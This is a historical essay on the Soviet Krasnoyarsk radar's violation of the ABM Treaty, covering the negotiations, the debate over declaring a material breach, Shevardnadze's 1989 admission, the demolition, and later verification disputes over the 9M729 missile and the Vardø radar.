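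Karpov's reading fits Agreed Statement F better. The statement exempts radars "provided for" in Article VI, and that article provides for warning radars on a country's own periphery. It is a stretch to say that the article also provides for any radar it doesn't forbid, so the American case relied on the claim that a replacement does not count as "deployed". But the treaty plainly allowed the old stations to stay, and it would have been odd to let two countries keep warning radars forever but never improve them. Shevardnadze agreed that modernization was allowed, but maintained that this did not cover an ABM radar.

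The Soviet side also charged that the new radars had elements that would let them perform as well as missile-defense radars, which the State Department denied. But the main complaint, about where the radars stood, was about the treaty's wording, and a court could have decided it from the text. Shultz kept to the wording and saw no use in letting Soviet experts see Thule. "What you see is not as important as what we say," he told Shevardnadze, who had offered to drop the complaint if a visit showed no violation. Even if the complaint was justified, it would not have made the Krasnoyarsk radar legal, and Washington refused every proposal to trade one issue for the other.

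### Ten years, then a space center

On July 19, 1988, Karpov told reporters in Moscow that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar, in a way that the United States could verify, if both countries agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. This was the "last resort" of the previous November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*, he did not mention Thule or Fylingdales, and he repeated that the station was for tracking "space objects". The Americans would not make concessions to get a violation corrected. It was also unclear what they would be giving up, because the two sides had been arguing for months about which tests the treaty allowed Reagan's missile-defense program to conduct.

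In September Gorbachev went to Krasnoyarsk and proposed turning the station into an international center for space research. Shevardnadze explained the plan to Shultz in Washington. Soviet, American, Indian, Japanese and other scientists would run the center together, and if they found parts that violated the treaty, Soviet crews would remove them. Shevardnadze thought this a "very noble idea" and could not see why anyone would destroy a building that science could use. He added that the ten-year offer was still open and that the new offer did not depend on American concessions at Thule.

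Shultz asked whether the radar would still be there. He was interested if the Soviet Union meant to dismantle it and put a science center in its place. But if scientists were to use the radar itself, the problem would remain, because the owner could easily convert it back. He wanted nothing left with the physical characteristics of a large phased-array radar, "in whole or in part".

At the next day's talks, Soviet negotiators offered to destroy the face of the transmitter but keep its building and the receiver, according to the second *Memorandum of Conversation* in Foreign Relations of the United States. William Burns, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted both buildings gone, though he did not mind if the power plant and offices stayed. On September 27 Karpov suggested that they agree that the radar "would be dismantled" and work out the details later. According to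 the *Memorandum for the Record* in Foreign Relations of the United States, Burns replied that he needed to know what the Soviet side meant by "dismantled."

At the experts' meeting on October 31, the Soviet delegation finally gave technical reasons for its claim. One of its experts, Sidorov, listed six features that he said kept the radar from giving early warning. It lacked the computers and algorithms to process large amounts of data in real time. Its computers could not cope with jamming. It used the kind of signals that space-tracking radars use. It had no shelter against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, no independent power supply, and no real-time link for sending its data. Changing the computing would take two or three years, and adding the shelter and power supply would require a new radar.

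The Americans could not confirm most of this from outside, and some of it meant little at an unfinished station. Votintsev said that the software for the earlier Daryal stations had come years after the buildings, so an unfinished one would have lacked working algorithms anyway. Sidorov's claim about signals concerned transmissions that the radar was not yet making regularly. A missing shelter and power supply would have been better evidence, because a station meant to work through a nuclear attack needs both. But Yazov and the other ministers had been bargaining over this radar for a year, and another expert, Vasil'yev, said that it would take three or four years just to restart and finish construction, during which builders could have added a good deal.

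By then the dispute had shifted from the radar's purpose to how much of it would remain. Burns told the meeting that any solution had to restore the lead time the treaty was meant to provide, remove all forbidden capability, and add no new obligations "such as on-site inspections". An international center would have required foreigners to stay at the site to check that the radar was still being used for science. Demolition could be verified without them, since a satellite could confirm that the two large buildings were gone.

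### Was it a material breach?

The most serious charge the United States could make about the radar under international law was that it was a material breach. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one side of a two-country treaty allows the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. One form of material breach is the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's "object or purpose". The convention's official commentary, which the White House staff paper of July 1988 cited, says that the breach must be serious but that the provision need not be fundamental and can be a lesser rule that helped persuade a country to join.

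The staff paper that Powell sent to Reagan before a meeting on July 6 considered separately whether the radar met the definition of a material breach and whether to say so then. A majority, including the Pentagon, the CIA director and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought it met the definition because the construction already finished had used up warning time. Twenty senators, four of them Democrats, had written to Reagan urging the same conclusion. They argued that the radar would have about ten times the power of each of the 12 radars planned in 1969 for a nationwide American defense, and that its inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning, which suggested battle management.

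The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed for four reasons. Washington had known about the radar for years, had already called it a serious violation and demanded its removal, had evidence that work had stopped, and had heard hints that Moscow might take it down. These were reasons for not changing the label at that moment, and they have little bearing on the definition of material breach.

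At the meeting, Max Kampelman, the State Department's counselor, reported a better legal objection from the department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, who held that the radar was not a material breach because it was not operating. Herres agreed, calling the station a structure "which someday could house a radar". He argued that even after it was switched on, there would be time to respond while its crew calibrated it, and that one radar gave little help to a country planning to break out of the treaty. Attorney General Edwin Meese answered that a burglar who climbs in through a window and out again has still committed a crime. Meese's comparison suits the treaty better, because a government that built everything except the last stage would have used up most of the warning that the ban on such radars was supposed to give. Herres's point about one radar is stronger, because the definition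 of material breach also requires the violation to be serious.

William Webster, the CIA director, told Reagan that the radar was probably built where it was because it filled a gap and the proper location was "all wasteland". He still thought it was a material breach.

Those who wanted a declaration of material breach said it was the only honest course. They argued that if this administration could not call such a clear case a breach, later ones would never act on less clear violations. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said that "verification is worthless without compliance". Burns, who was to lead the American delegation at the treaty's five-year review, wanted to use the threat of a declaration as leverage and offered to try for a settlement before Reagan made one.

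The case against declaring a material breach rested on the fact that no agency had proposed a response that required it. The United States could already respond to a violation in any way that stayed within the treaty, and a declaration would add the right to go outside it. Kampelman called the phrase "magic words" that everyone would hear as preparation for withdrawal. The staff paper warned that Congress might then pass laws to hold the administration to the treaty, which could limit the missile-defense program. Moscow might also read a declaration without action as weakness. Kampelman read out a passage in which Sofaer said that if the United States declared a breach and did nothing, it might lose the political ability to act later.

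Paul Nitze, the veteran arms negotiator, saw no practical gain in declaring a material breach. Under the Vienna Convention, a government that wants to suspend a treaty must wait at least three months and may then have to go to the UN Secretary-General. Nitze expected this procedure to tie the United States up for years. Heiser and colleagues pictured the press asking afterwards what had changed at the site and what the president would do about it, and the answer to both was nothing. They also foresaw the chairman of the Joint Chiefs having to admit to Congress that he did not think the unfinished radar was militarily significant. Officials had tried before to agree on responses to Soviet violations and had mostly failed. The best new idea in the memorandum was to keep some old missile submarines that the Navy was due to retire.

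The administration could have prepared a response first, and Carlucci conceded that it should have had one ready. That is probably the fairest criticism in the debate, because Washington had been publicly accusing Moscow since January 1984.

The Los Angeles Times reported that the group had recommended a declaration, but the minutes record a divided discussion that ended after 43 minutes without a decision. In August Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive 312* (Foreign Relations of the United States), which had the delegation warn Moscow that the United States would have to consider a declaration after the review. It also ordered the Pentagon to prepare responses by November 1. The White House announced the warning on August 8 in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

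### The treaty review and the price of a new treaty

The review opened in Geneva on August 24, 1988. The American instructions required that both radar buildings be demolished and their foundations destroyed with explosives, and ruled out any settlement that only removed equipment.

Over lunch that day Karpov told Burns that Moscow recognized that the radar "is in the wrong location". The *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States* quotes this from Burns's telephoned reports to the White House. Karpov offered to fit baffles that would limit the beam to angles useful for space tracking, and to let Americans inspect them. When Burns showed no interest, Karpov said his government might have to destroy the radar but would want a joint statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty. Three days later he asked that the United States not "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way. On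 August 30 he said he had no authority to promise destruction and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed it. He then suggested running the station jointly for deep-space tracking, an early form of the space center. Washington told Burns to refuse, and the review ended the next day with separate statements.

Edward Ifft, an American negotiator in Geneva, thought that both sides had missed a chance. In a restricted cable (Ifft (1988), in *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*), he proposed working on a promise to dismantle the radar together with a favorable sentence about the treaty. His government's instructions made that difficult because they forbade the delegation from using any language suggesting that the treaty was working effectively. By late September, Shultz was willing to offer Shevardnadze a statement of satisfaction with the treaty if the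 radar came down. Ifft reported that some members of the American delegation were "full of undisguised glee" that the review had failed.

A Soviet negotiator, Yuri Roslyakov, had told Ifft on August 31 that the radar was a "stupid mistake". He later said that the men responsible were dead, which was only partly true, because Marshal Ogarkov, who by Votintsev's account had insisted on the site, lived until 1994. Roslyakov also said that Gorbachev was not to blame and that a settlement must not humiliate him. Ifft thought Washington should accept the Soviet proposal to agree on criteria for telling missile-defense radars from space-tracking radars, although the delegates had instructions to reject it. He wrote that the lack of such criteria in 1972 had made the cover story for Krasnoyarsk possible, and that without them the same problem could recur.

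The United States applied stronger pressure by refusing to sign other agreements. In its closing statement, posted by the Federation of American Scientists (1988), it said that the radar's existence made it impossible to conclude new agreements on strategic arms or on defense and space. The strategic arms treaty, START, was to cut long-range nuclear forces by about half. Kampelman had told the July meeting that this refusal was already a response to the violation. It required no legal finding or weapons program, and Washington gave up little by it in 1988 because the two sides were still far from finishing START. But Moscow wanted the treaty, and the unfinished radar was blocking it.

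Some in Moscow were content to wait, and Roslyakov had wondered aloud whether it might be better to settle with the next administration. Reagan never declared a material breach. On January 18, 1989, two days before he left office, he wrote in his diary that the question had come up again and added, "We do not have time to change that to a 'Material Breach,'" according to a second *Editorial Note* in Foreign Relations of the United States.

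## 1989 and after: the admission, the demolition and the radar that replaced it

Moscow retreated gradually. In July 1988 the Soviet news agency Tass reported an offer to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar. Three days later it corrected the report to say that the offer covered only the equipment, not the station itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tass Corrects Report on Radar Base Offer to U.S* (1988). In October the government gave the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences for use as an international space center, still without admitting a violation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* reported. Late that year the State Department announced that Moscow had agreed to destroy the parts Washington considered illegal. In September 1989 Gorbachev gave up the whole station without asking for anything in return. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze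 told the Soviet parliament that building it had violated the ABM Treaty.

### An offer without conditions

On September 21, 1989, Shevardnadze gave President George H. W. Bush a letter in which Gorbachev promised to take down the radar without conditions. Secretary of State James Baker called the letter "long, detailed and technical", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shevardnadze Gives Bush New Arms Proposals*. Baker and Shevardnadze met over the next two days at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where Shevardnadze announced that the Soviet Union would dismantle the station completely.

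Shevardnadze also dropped Moscow's larger demand that START, the strategic arms treaty, be accompanied by an agreement limiting weapons in space. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*, he said that his government would sign and ratify START without a space agreement, though it still expected both sides to abide by the ABM Treaty.

In November 1987 he and five colleagues had described dismantling the equipment as a "last resort", to be traded for a ten-year American promise not to leave the ABM Treaty. Two years later Moscow gave up the buildings as well and received no promise. One likely reason is that the promise would by then have prevented little that the United States was about to do. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported that Congress had repeatedly cut funding for Reagan's missile-defense program. The Bush administration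 had also reduced the goal from a leakproof national shield to a limited defense against accidental launches, which it did not expect before the next century. Several senior American officials, asked why Gorbachev had conceded so much, told reporters to ask the Soviets.

### What Shevardnadze admitted

On October 23 Shevardnadze gave the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, its first report of this kind on foreign policy in more than fifty years. He said the Soviet Union had spent years defending the ABM Treaty as the basis of strategic stability while it built a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid". In the translation printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, he said the construction "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He added that the leaders had finally understood that the installation "had been built at the wrong place".

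Shevardnadze conceded more about the treaty than he had to. Soviet crews had never finished the radar, so a government lawyer could have argued that the Soviet Union had not yet deployed it. Shevardnadze said instead that building it violated the treaty, as the Americans had maintained.

By "the wrong place", Shevardnadze almost certainly meant that the station was for early warning, because the treaty allowed a space-tracking radar anywhere in the country. He did not say so outright in the passages that Western newspapers quoted. A station for directing interceptors would also have been illegal there, but he said nothing to support the charge that this was its purpose.

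He made no concession on the American radars at Thule and Fylingdales, telling the deputies that dismantling its own station gave the Soviet Union the legal and moral right to demand a clear answer about them. He did not name the people who had chosen Yeniseysk, though he said that the leaders should have asked who they were and who had approved spending "millions and millions of rubles". According to Foreign Relations of the United States, Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, put the cost in September 1988 at "perhaps as much as a billion rubles", nearly three times General Surikov's figure. Karpov was then arguing for keeping as much of the station as possible, so he had a reason to give a high figure.

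### Four years to learn the truth

Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out, and some time to learn "the whole truth and the whole history about the station". The four years fit better with the time since he and Gorbachev took office in 1985 than with the time since the first American complaints, which came in September 1983, six years before the speech. One newspaper report counted from the complaints, but The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Minister Sees End to Warsaw* (1989) reported that Gorbachev's government had taken four years to determine that the location broke the treaty.

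Determining the station's location did not take four years. The paper that Shevardnadze signed in November 1987 began with the American charge that the station was an inward-facing missile-warning radar inside the country, and it did not dispute the charge. By then, Vitaly Katayev's internal note conceding the violation was eleven months old, though Shevardnadze may not have read it.

In August 1988 Karpov had also conceded to the American negotiator William Burns, in almost the same words as the speech, that the radar was "in the wrong location". It is hard to believe that he knew this and his minister, Shevardnadze, did not. Yet the next month Shevardnadze was still telling Secretary of State Shultz that it would be a pity to dismantle a radar that offered such a good basis for peaceful joint work.

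He may have learned the history of the decision late, since Colonel General Votintsev mentions no diplomats in the quarrel over the site. His hint that the military had misled the civilian leaders is credible for his first year or so in office, but not for 1988. Another report of the speech, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, began by saying that the leadership had known of the violation for some time.

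None of the quoted passages mentions that crews were still building during those four years, and kept on for more than two years after Gorbachev came to power. Karpov had readily told the Americans that the decision to build dated from the time of Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, but Gorbachev chose not to stop the work until October 1987.

### Why demolish it, and why confess?

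Moscow could have had different reasons for demolishing the radar and for admitting the violation. Washington had demanded demolition but had not required a confession. The Soviet government could have taken the station down while still insisting that it was a space-tracking radar the country no longer needed. Karpov had sought something close to that in 1988, when he asked the United States not to humiliate his government if it gave way.

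The Soviet Union's interest in reaching a START agreement explains the demolition well. The United States had said since 1988 that it would conclude no new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood, and officials described START as 80 to 90 percent complete by the end of Reagan's term. When critics complained that he was forgetting Soviet interests, Shevardnadze answered that the government was saving the ABM Treaty and opening the way to the strategic arms agreement.

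American missile defense is a more doubtful explanation. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, an editorial on the speech, pointed out that the radar had helped Reagan argue that Soviet violations compelled the United States to pursue its own defenses, a rationale that "has now vanished, as Shevardnadze no doubt intended". He may well have hoped for this, since the radar had embarrassed Soviet officials who accused Washington of undermining the ABM Treaty.

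But the confession gave supporters of missile defense a new argument. Ten days after the speech, Fisher's *What If Moscow Has Its Own SDI* (1989), a Heritage Foundation paper, argued that since Moscow had begun to admit things it had long denied, it should now admit that it had been working on strategic defenses since before Reagan's program existed. Fisher would have had less basis for this argument if Moscow had demolished the radar without confessing. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* used official Soviet documents to study the response to Reagan's program. It concluded that the program was not a decisive factor in advancing the arms talks, although Soviet leaders were seriously worried about it. That finding is about the negotiations as a whole, but it makes it less likely that fear of American defenses led Moscow to demolish this radar.

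The confession makes more sense as a move in Soviet politics. Shevardnadze confessed to his own parliament, a month after he had told Baker that the radar would be dismantled, and he discussed the radar alongside the invasion of Afghanistan. He said that he and Gorbachev had learned of the 1979 invasion from the radio and newspapers, because a few people had made the decision "behind the party's and the people's back". In the translated excerpts in Shevardnadze (1989), *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, he also made a case for his own ministry, saying that diplomats should give the country's highest bodies prompter and more precise information when Soviet positions conflicted with international opinion and legal norms.

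The radar was an excellent example for Shevardnadze, a minister who wanted more say over military decisions. The military had put it in an illegal place, diplomats had defended it abroad for years, and now the country had to pay to demolish it. He could also safely blame the Brezhnev leadership, which was no longer in power. Gorbachev's policy of openness allowed him to speak this way, and he appealed to it when he told the deputies that it was very important "not to hide" mistakes "but to admit and correct them". A senior State Department official welcomed the speech, saying that the straighter Moscow could be about such issues, the greater the confidence in it.

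The policy of openness can't fully explain the admission, because it was already in force when Shevardnadze signed the 1987 paper. But by October 1989, Moscow had already promised to demolish the radar without getting anything in return, so an admission no longer weakened its bargaining position.

### The demolition

The Soviet Union decided to dismantle the radar in September 1989, but the work began about eight months later. Many accounts, including *Plugging the Air Defense 'Gorbachev Gap'* (2017) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, date the dismantling itself to 1989. In late May 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, a reprinted Washington Post story, cited an American source who said that evidence of the work had appeared "only in recent days". By the story's account, the Soviet government was trying to clear the way for START. Gorbachev was also about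 to fly to Washington for the summit that Baker and Shevardnadze had arranged in Wyoming.

The story mentions no inspectors. The Americans had not wanted any in 1988, and the evidence of May 1990 most likely came from satellites, though the source did not say so. The published record is less clear on when the crews finished, or whether they broke up the foundations as Washington had demanded in 1988.

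Some Soviet citizens thought the demolition was a mistake. The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified American documents, holds a translation of readers' letters about it. P. Kulibaba of Pyatigorsk wrote that without the station foreign aircraft and missiles would become "invisible to us", and that its loss was another blow to an already weak economy. Kulibaba evidently assumed that the station was meant to detect missiles. Another writer linked the radar to the monuments to Lenin that people were attacking with sledgehammers in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

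### The second radar at Yeniseysk

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, which ended the rule that warning radars had to stand on the country's edge. Russia could then openly build a warning radar in central Siberia. By 2014 the antennas of a new station near Yeniseysk were visible in satellite pictures, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, a website that Podvig runs. He noted that it covered "very much the same sector" as the old radar would have. The new station is a Voronezh-DM, a type that Russia has built since the 2000s. In June 2017 it was running in test mode, and the government planned to put it on combat duty by the end of that year. *Early warning* lists it as operational in 2026.

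Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired air-defense officer quoted in the Sputnik article, said the earlier radar, a Daryal-U near Yeniseysk, "was supposed to" cover the gap in Soviet missile warning toward the North Pacific and Alaska. He blamed Gorbachev for giving in to American pressure and leaving the gap open for 28 years. His complaint makes sense only if the radar was meant for early warning, because losing a space-tracking station would not have left that gap.

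Khodarenok's statement is weaker evidence than it looks. The article gives no sign that he took part in the original decision, and he could have learned the explanation from Votintsev's memoir. By 2017 a Russian commentator also risked nothing by contradicting the old Soviet account.

The new station itself is better evidence, especially against the argument that Yeniseysk was too poor a site for early warning. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists had rejected that purpose partly because a radar so far inland would detect missiles late. The Voronezh-DM has the same drawback. Sputnik reports a range of 6,000 kilometers, but at that distance the curve of the earth hides everything below an altitude of about 2,400 kilometers, which is higher than a submarine's missile normally climbs. The extra range therefore gains little time against such missiles. Russia built a warning radar there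 anyway, although no treaty prevented it from choosing the coast.

This does not prove that the planners of 1979 reasoned the same way. Russia may have returned to Yeniseysk partly because the abandoned project's roads and power lines were still there. But Votintsev's memoir, Katayev's note and the CIA's 1986 study are also evidence of the Soviet purpose, and the later station is consistent with all three.

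The Soviet Union said the radar would track objects in space, and that would also be true of its replacement. Khodarenok said that Voronezh radars catalogue dead satellites and rocket boosters, and Russia's space-surveillance service uses the whole warning network to track objects in low orbits. Russia also has radars built specially for space surveillance at Zelenchukskaya in the North Caucasus, and is adding a site near Nakhodka on the Pacific coast.

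It is harder to judge from the new station whether the Krasnoyarsk radar was meant for battle management, because Russia has no nationwide defense for the station to serve. *Early warning* lists 68 short-range interceptors, all at five sites around Moscow, with their own battle-management radar at Sofrino. Russia evidently finds a radar at Yeniseysk worth having without interceptors nearby, which weakens the old argument that the location made sense only as part of a missile defense. But the Soviet Union of the 1980s was richer and more heavily armed than Russia, so what Russia did not build after 2002 is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders might have added later.

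The two radars also operate at different wavelengths, tens of centimeters for the Voronezh-DM and a meter or more for the Daryal type. Shorter waves are less affected by the blackout that nuclear explosions cause, so the new radar would work better during an attack. If it proved able to guide interceptors, that would not show that the old one could have.

The American government had not settled the question either. In 1987, officials responded to a question that described nine Soviet radars of this family as battle-management radars. They replied, in a document now among the CIA's declassified papers, that the government had not determined that all nine were, but was concerned that the radars might be part of preparations for a territorial defense. Shevardnadze's admission did not resolve that concern, because a radar built only for early warning would also have been illegal at Yeniseysk.

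## 1987 to 2019: whether inspections and new commissions settled later disputes

In December 1987, while the Krasnoyarsk radar stood unfinished, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, followed in July 1991. Under each treaty, the two governments exchanged data, inspected some of each other's sites and took complaints to a new commission. These arrangements worked well for counting missiles but did not settle a later dispute over how far one Russian missile could fly. The ABM Treaty never had inspections, and a dispute over a radar in Norway was still open when the United States left the treaty in 2002.

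### What the new treaties added

The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, as published by the U.S. Department of State, required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their missiles and launchers, and to update them every six months. Inspectors could check the first list in person and watch the missiles being destroyed. For 13 years they could also return at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first and ten times a year by the end. American inspectors could permanently monitor the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. The two countries carried out more than 200 inspections in 1988, according to a history posted by the Federation of American Scientists. By mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

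Inspectors could visit only places that were, or had once been, on the other side's list. The treaty also exempted launch sites for research and development.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* lists twelve types of inspection and exhibition under START, including inspections of suspect sites and exhibitions to show that one kind of weapon could be told from another. START also addressed the old dispute over encoded radio signals from missile tests. Under START rules posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the testing side had 65 days after each flight to explain the format and encoding of all the missile's broadcasts except those from the reentry vehicle. The other side no longer had to reveal which channels it was intercepting.

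The commissions changed less. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission met whenever either side asked. Like the commission of 1972, it was private, had no neutral members and could do nothing without the consent of both governments. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* sets out stricter deadlines for START's commission. A government with an urgent concern could ask for a special session, which could last no longer than 30 days, and propose a "visit with special right of access" to the suspect site. The accused government had seven days to reply, but it could make a counterproposal, and nobody could order a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by allowing challenge inspections that the accused government has no right to refuse.

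### What would have helped at Krasnoyarsk

An exchange of data would probably have changed the most. The Americans found the station after two years or more of construction, when Moscow had already spent heavily on it. If the ABM Treaty had required a list of large radars, updated every six months, Moscow would have had to declare the station when work began or break the treaty by leaving it out, and an omission is much easier to prove than a false purpose. Moscow would presumably still have said the station was for space tracking, but the Americans could have objected while there was little to demolish.

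In 1988 a Soviet expert claimed that the station lacked several things a warning radar would need, such as a shelter against electromagnetic pulse. Inspectors who returned several times a year could have seen whether the builders were adding these, which the single visit in 1987 could not show. But a missing shelter proves little until a station is complete, and by then it would have been too late.

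START's deadlines would have made almost no difference in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, because the Soviet commissioner, Starodubov, answered the American complaint at the same session where he heard it. He could also still have declined a visit under START's rules.

### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty defined range much better than the ABM Treaty defined space tracking. A cruise missile's range was the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion". But one exception still depended on intended use. To let navies and air forces test missiles meant for ships and aircraft, the treaty allowed them to fire those missiles any distance from a fixed launcher on land, provided that the launcher was used only for tests.

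The United States accused Russia of using this exception as cover. American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, raised it with Moscow in 2013 and went public in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The first public finding did not name a missile or cite any evidence.

In late November 2018, Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave reporters a fuller account in a briefing, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said that Russia had first flown a cruise missile called the 9M729 "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly a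 forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Coats added that Russia was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same site and probably expected them to hide the 9M729.

The charge therefore depended on the missile being the same in both sets of tests. Coats gave no tracking data that would let an outsider check this. The United States told the Russian government more, including the test coordinates, the designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved. Coats said the Russians kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the tests.

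Moscow did not acknowledge that the missile existed until Washington published its designation in late 2017. Moscow then said that the 9M729 was an upgraded missile for the mobile Iskander-M launcher system and had flown less than 480 kilometers at its maximum range in an exercise that September. The American charge concerned earlier flights from a fixed launcher, which this statement did not address. Moscow's change of story is a good reason to believe the Americans. Another is that two administrations with very different views of arms control made the same finding.

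The treaty's procedures did little to settle the dispute. The right to inspect had ended in 2001, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Even before then, it would not have covered the research launch site at Kapustin Yar, the proving ground in southern Russia where the Americans said the tests took place. START's rule on radio data applied only to long-range ballistic missiles. A similar rule for cruise missiles might have helped a great deal, since a record of the fixed-launcher flights would have shown how far the missile flew.

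The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years (Reif, 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*), and again in December 2017. Experts from the two governments also met four times outside the commission, and the American broadcaster VOA reported that Washington had raised the violation at more than 30 bilateral meetings. At the last expert meeting, in Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range. In return, it wanted the United States to show that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel" and demanded that Russia destroy the system.

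Eight days later Russia held its display anyway, in a military theme park outside Moscow. The Americans stayed away. Foreign military attachés and reporters saw a launcher and a canister but not the missile, which was "not available for viewing", according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019). Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said the 9M729 was 53 centimeters longer than the older 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and a new guidance system. He said these changes reduced its range from 490 kilometers to 480, according to TASS's *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. He also said that factory workers loaded the fuel and that troops in the field could not add any.

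His last point shows why a display could not settle the matter. A missile's range depends on how much fuel it carries, and a visitor looking at a canister could not see the fuel or know which missile the canister was for. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* pointed out that Russia could give the name 9M729 to any missile it chose. A better test would have been to let American inspectors pick a missile from the stock and compare it with what they knew of the earlier tests, then fly it until its fuel ran out. That would have applied the treaty's definition directly, although Russia could have kept a longer-range version somewhere else.

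In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, Podvig (2019) nevertheless thought that the briefing deserved an answer. Matveyevsky had said that, apart from strategic missiles, every surface-to-surface missile launched from Kapustin Yar between 2008 and 2014 stayed below the treaty's limit. Podvig argued that if the Americans were right, they should say publicly that this was false, though he did not expect them to. He saw one possible loophole, that Matveyevsky's figures might have left out naval missiles. The two governments were now making opposite claims about specific flights from Kapustin Yar, and there was no third party to whom both could show their records.

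President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing the Russian violation and China's absence from the treaty. On December 4 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach, which Reagan never did over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Both countries suspended the treaty on February 2, 2019, and it ended on August 2. The Special Verification Commission did not meet that year, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

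### The radar at Vardø

Two decades earlier Russia had been the accuser, in a dispute over a radar at Vardø, an island town in northern Norway about 60 kilometers from the Russian border. The radar was American and was called Have Stare until it moved to Norway and became Globus II. It took part in two missile-defense tests while it was in California, and American crews began dismantling it for the move in late 1998, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012). The Norwegian government said that the radar would mainly monitor objects in space, including debris, and that only Norwegians would operate it.

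The dispute was still about the ABM Treaty, but the treaty's limit on powerful radars did not apply because Agreed Statement F capped only phased arrays, and Globus II is a dish that turns mechanically. Russia therefore had to argue from the radar's purpose, as the Americans had done over Yeniseysk. In its *Statement by Official Spokesman for the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2000), the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the radar was there to watch ballistic missile launches and could support an American missile defense, and that the treaty forbade putting such a radar outside American territory.

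Russia had a fairly strong case about what the radar would watch. Its designers had built it mainly to gather intelligence on ballistic missiles, with satellites as a secondary task, according to radartutorial.eu's *Card Index of Radar Sets*. Vardø is close to the submarines of Russia's Northern Fleet and to the launch site at Plesetsk. An unnamed Russian general said that anyone who wanted to monitor space junk would have put the radar near the equator, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*. Theodore Postol, an American physicist who studies missile defense, agreed. He said the radar could follow warheads and decoys for 10 to 15 minutes of flight and record how each appeared on radar, which would help the United States design a defense that could tell them apart.

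The argument about the equator is weaker than it sounds, because many satellites, and much of the debris they leave, pass over the poles, and northern Norway is a reasonable place to follow them. At a height of 1,000 kilometers, such an object comes above Vardø's horizon on every trip around the earth, but above the horizon of an equatorial radar on only about one trip in three. The equatorial radar does have the advantage of seeing objects in every kind of orbit, while a radar at Vardø can see objects at that height only if their orbits go beyond about 40 degrees north.

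The radar was also badly suited to early warning. Its beam is less than a tenth of a degree wide, or under two kilometers across at a distance of 1,000 kilometers, so it can examine an object closely once another sensor has found it but cannot search much of the sky. In 1998 Podvig said that using it to warn of submarine launches would clearly violate the treaty, but that Russia would need a major effort to prove this was the purpose (Federation of American Scientists, 1998).

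Norwegian officials weakened their own account of the radar's purpose. In early 2000 the defense minister called it a debris monitor but refused to discuss its "capacity and task in connection with intelligence", which were secret. That June Norway's intelligence service admitted that the United States had meant the radar to serve as a basis for missile-defense technology, according to *Vardo Radar* (2001), from the Center for Arms Control, Energy, and Environmental Studies in Moscow. The same page gives Podvig's view that the available data did not show whether the radar complied with the treaty.

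The Russian general thought it "especially outrageous" that the Americans had put the Globus II radar in Norway after forcing Moscow to give up the one near Krasnoyarsk. But the Americans had a stronger case in 1983, when they could compare the Siberian station with acknowledged Soviet warning radars. Russia had no similar evidence connecting Globus II to a missile defense, and the United States did not yet have a nationwide one.

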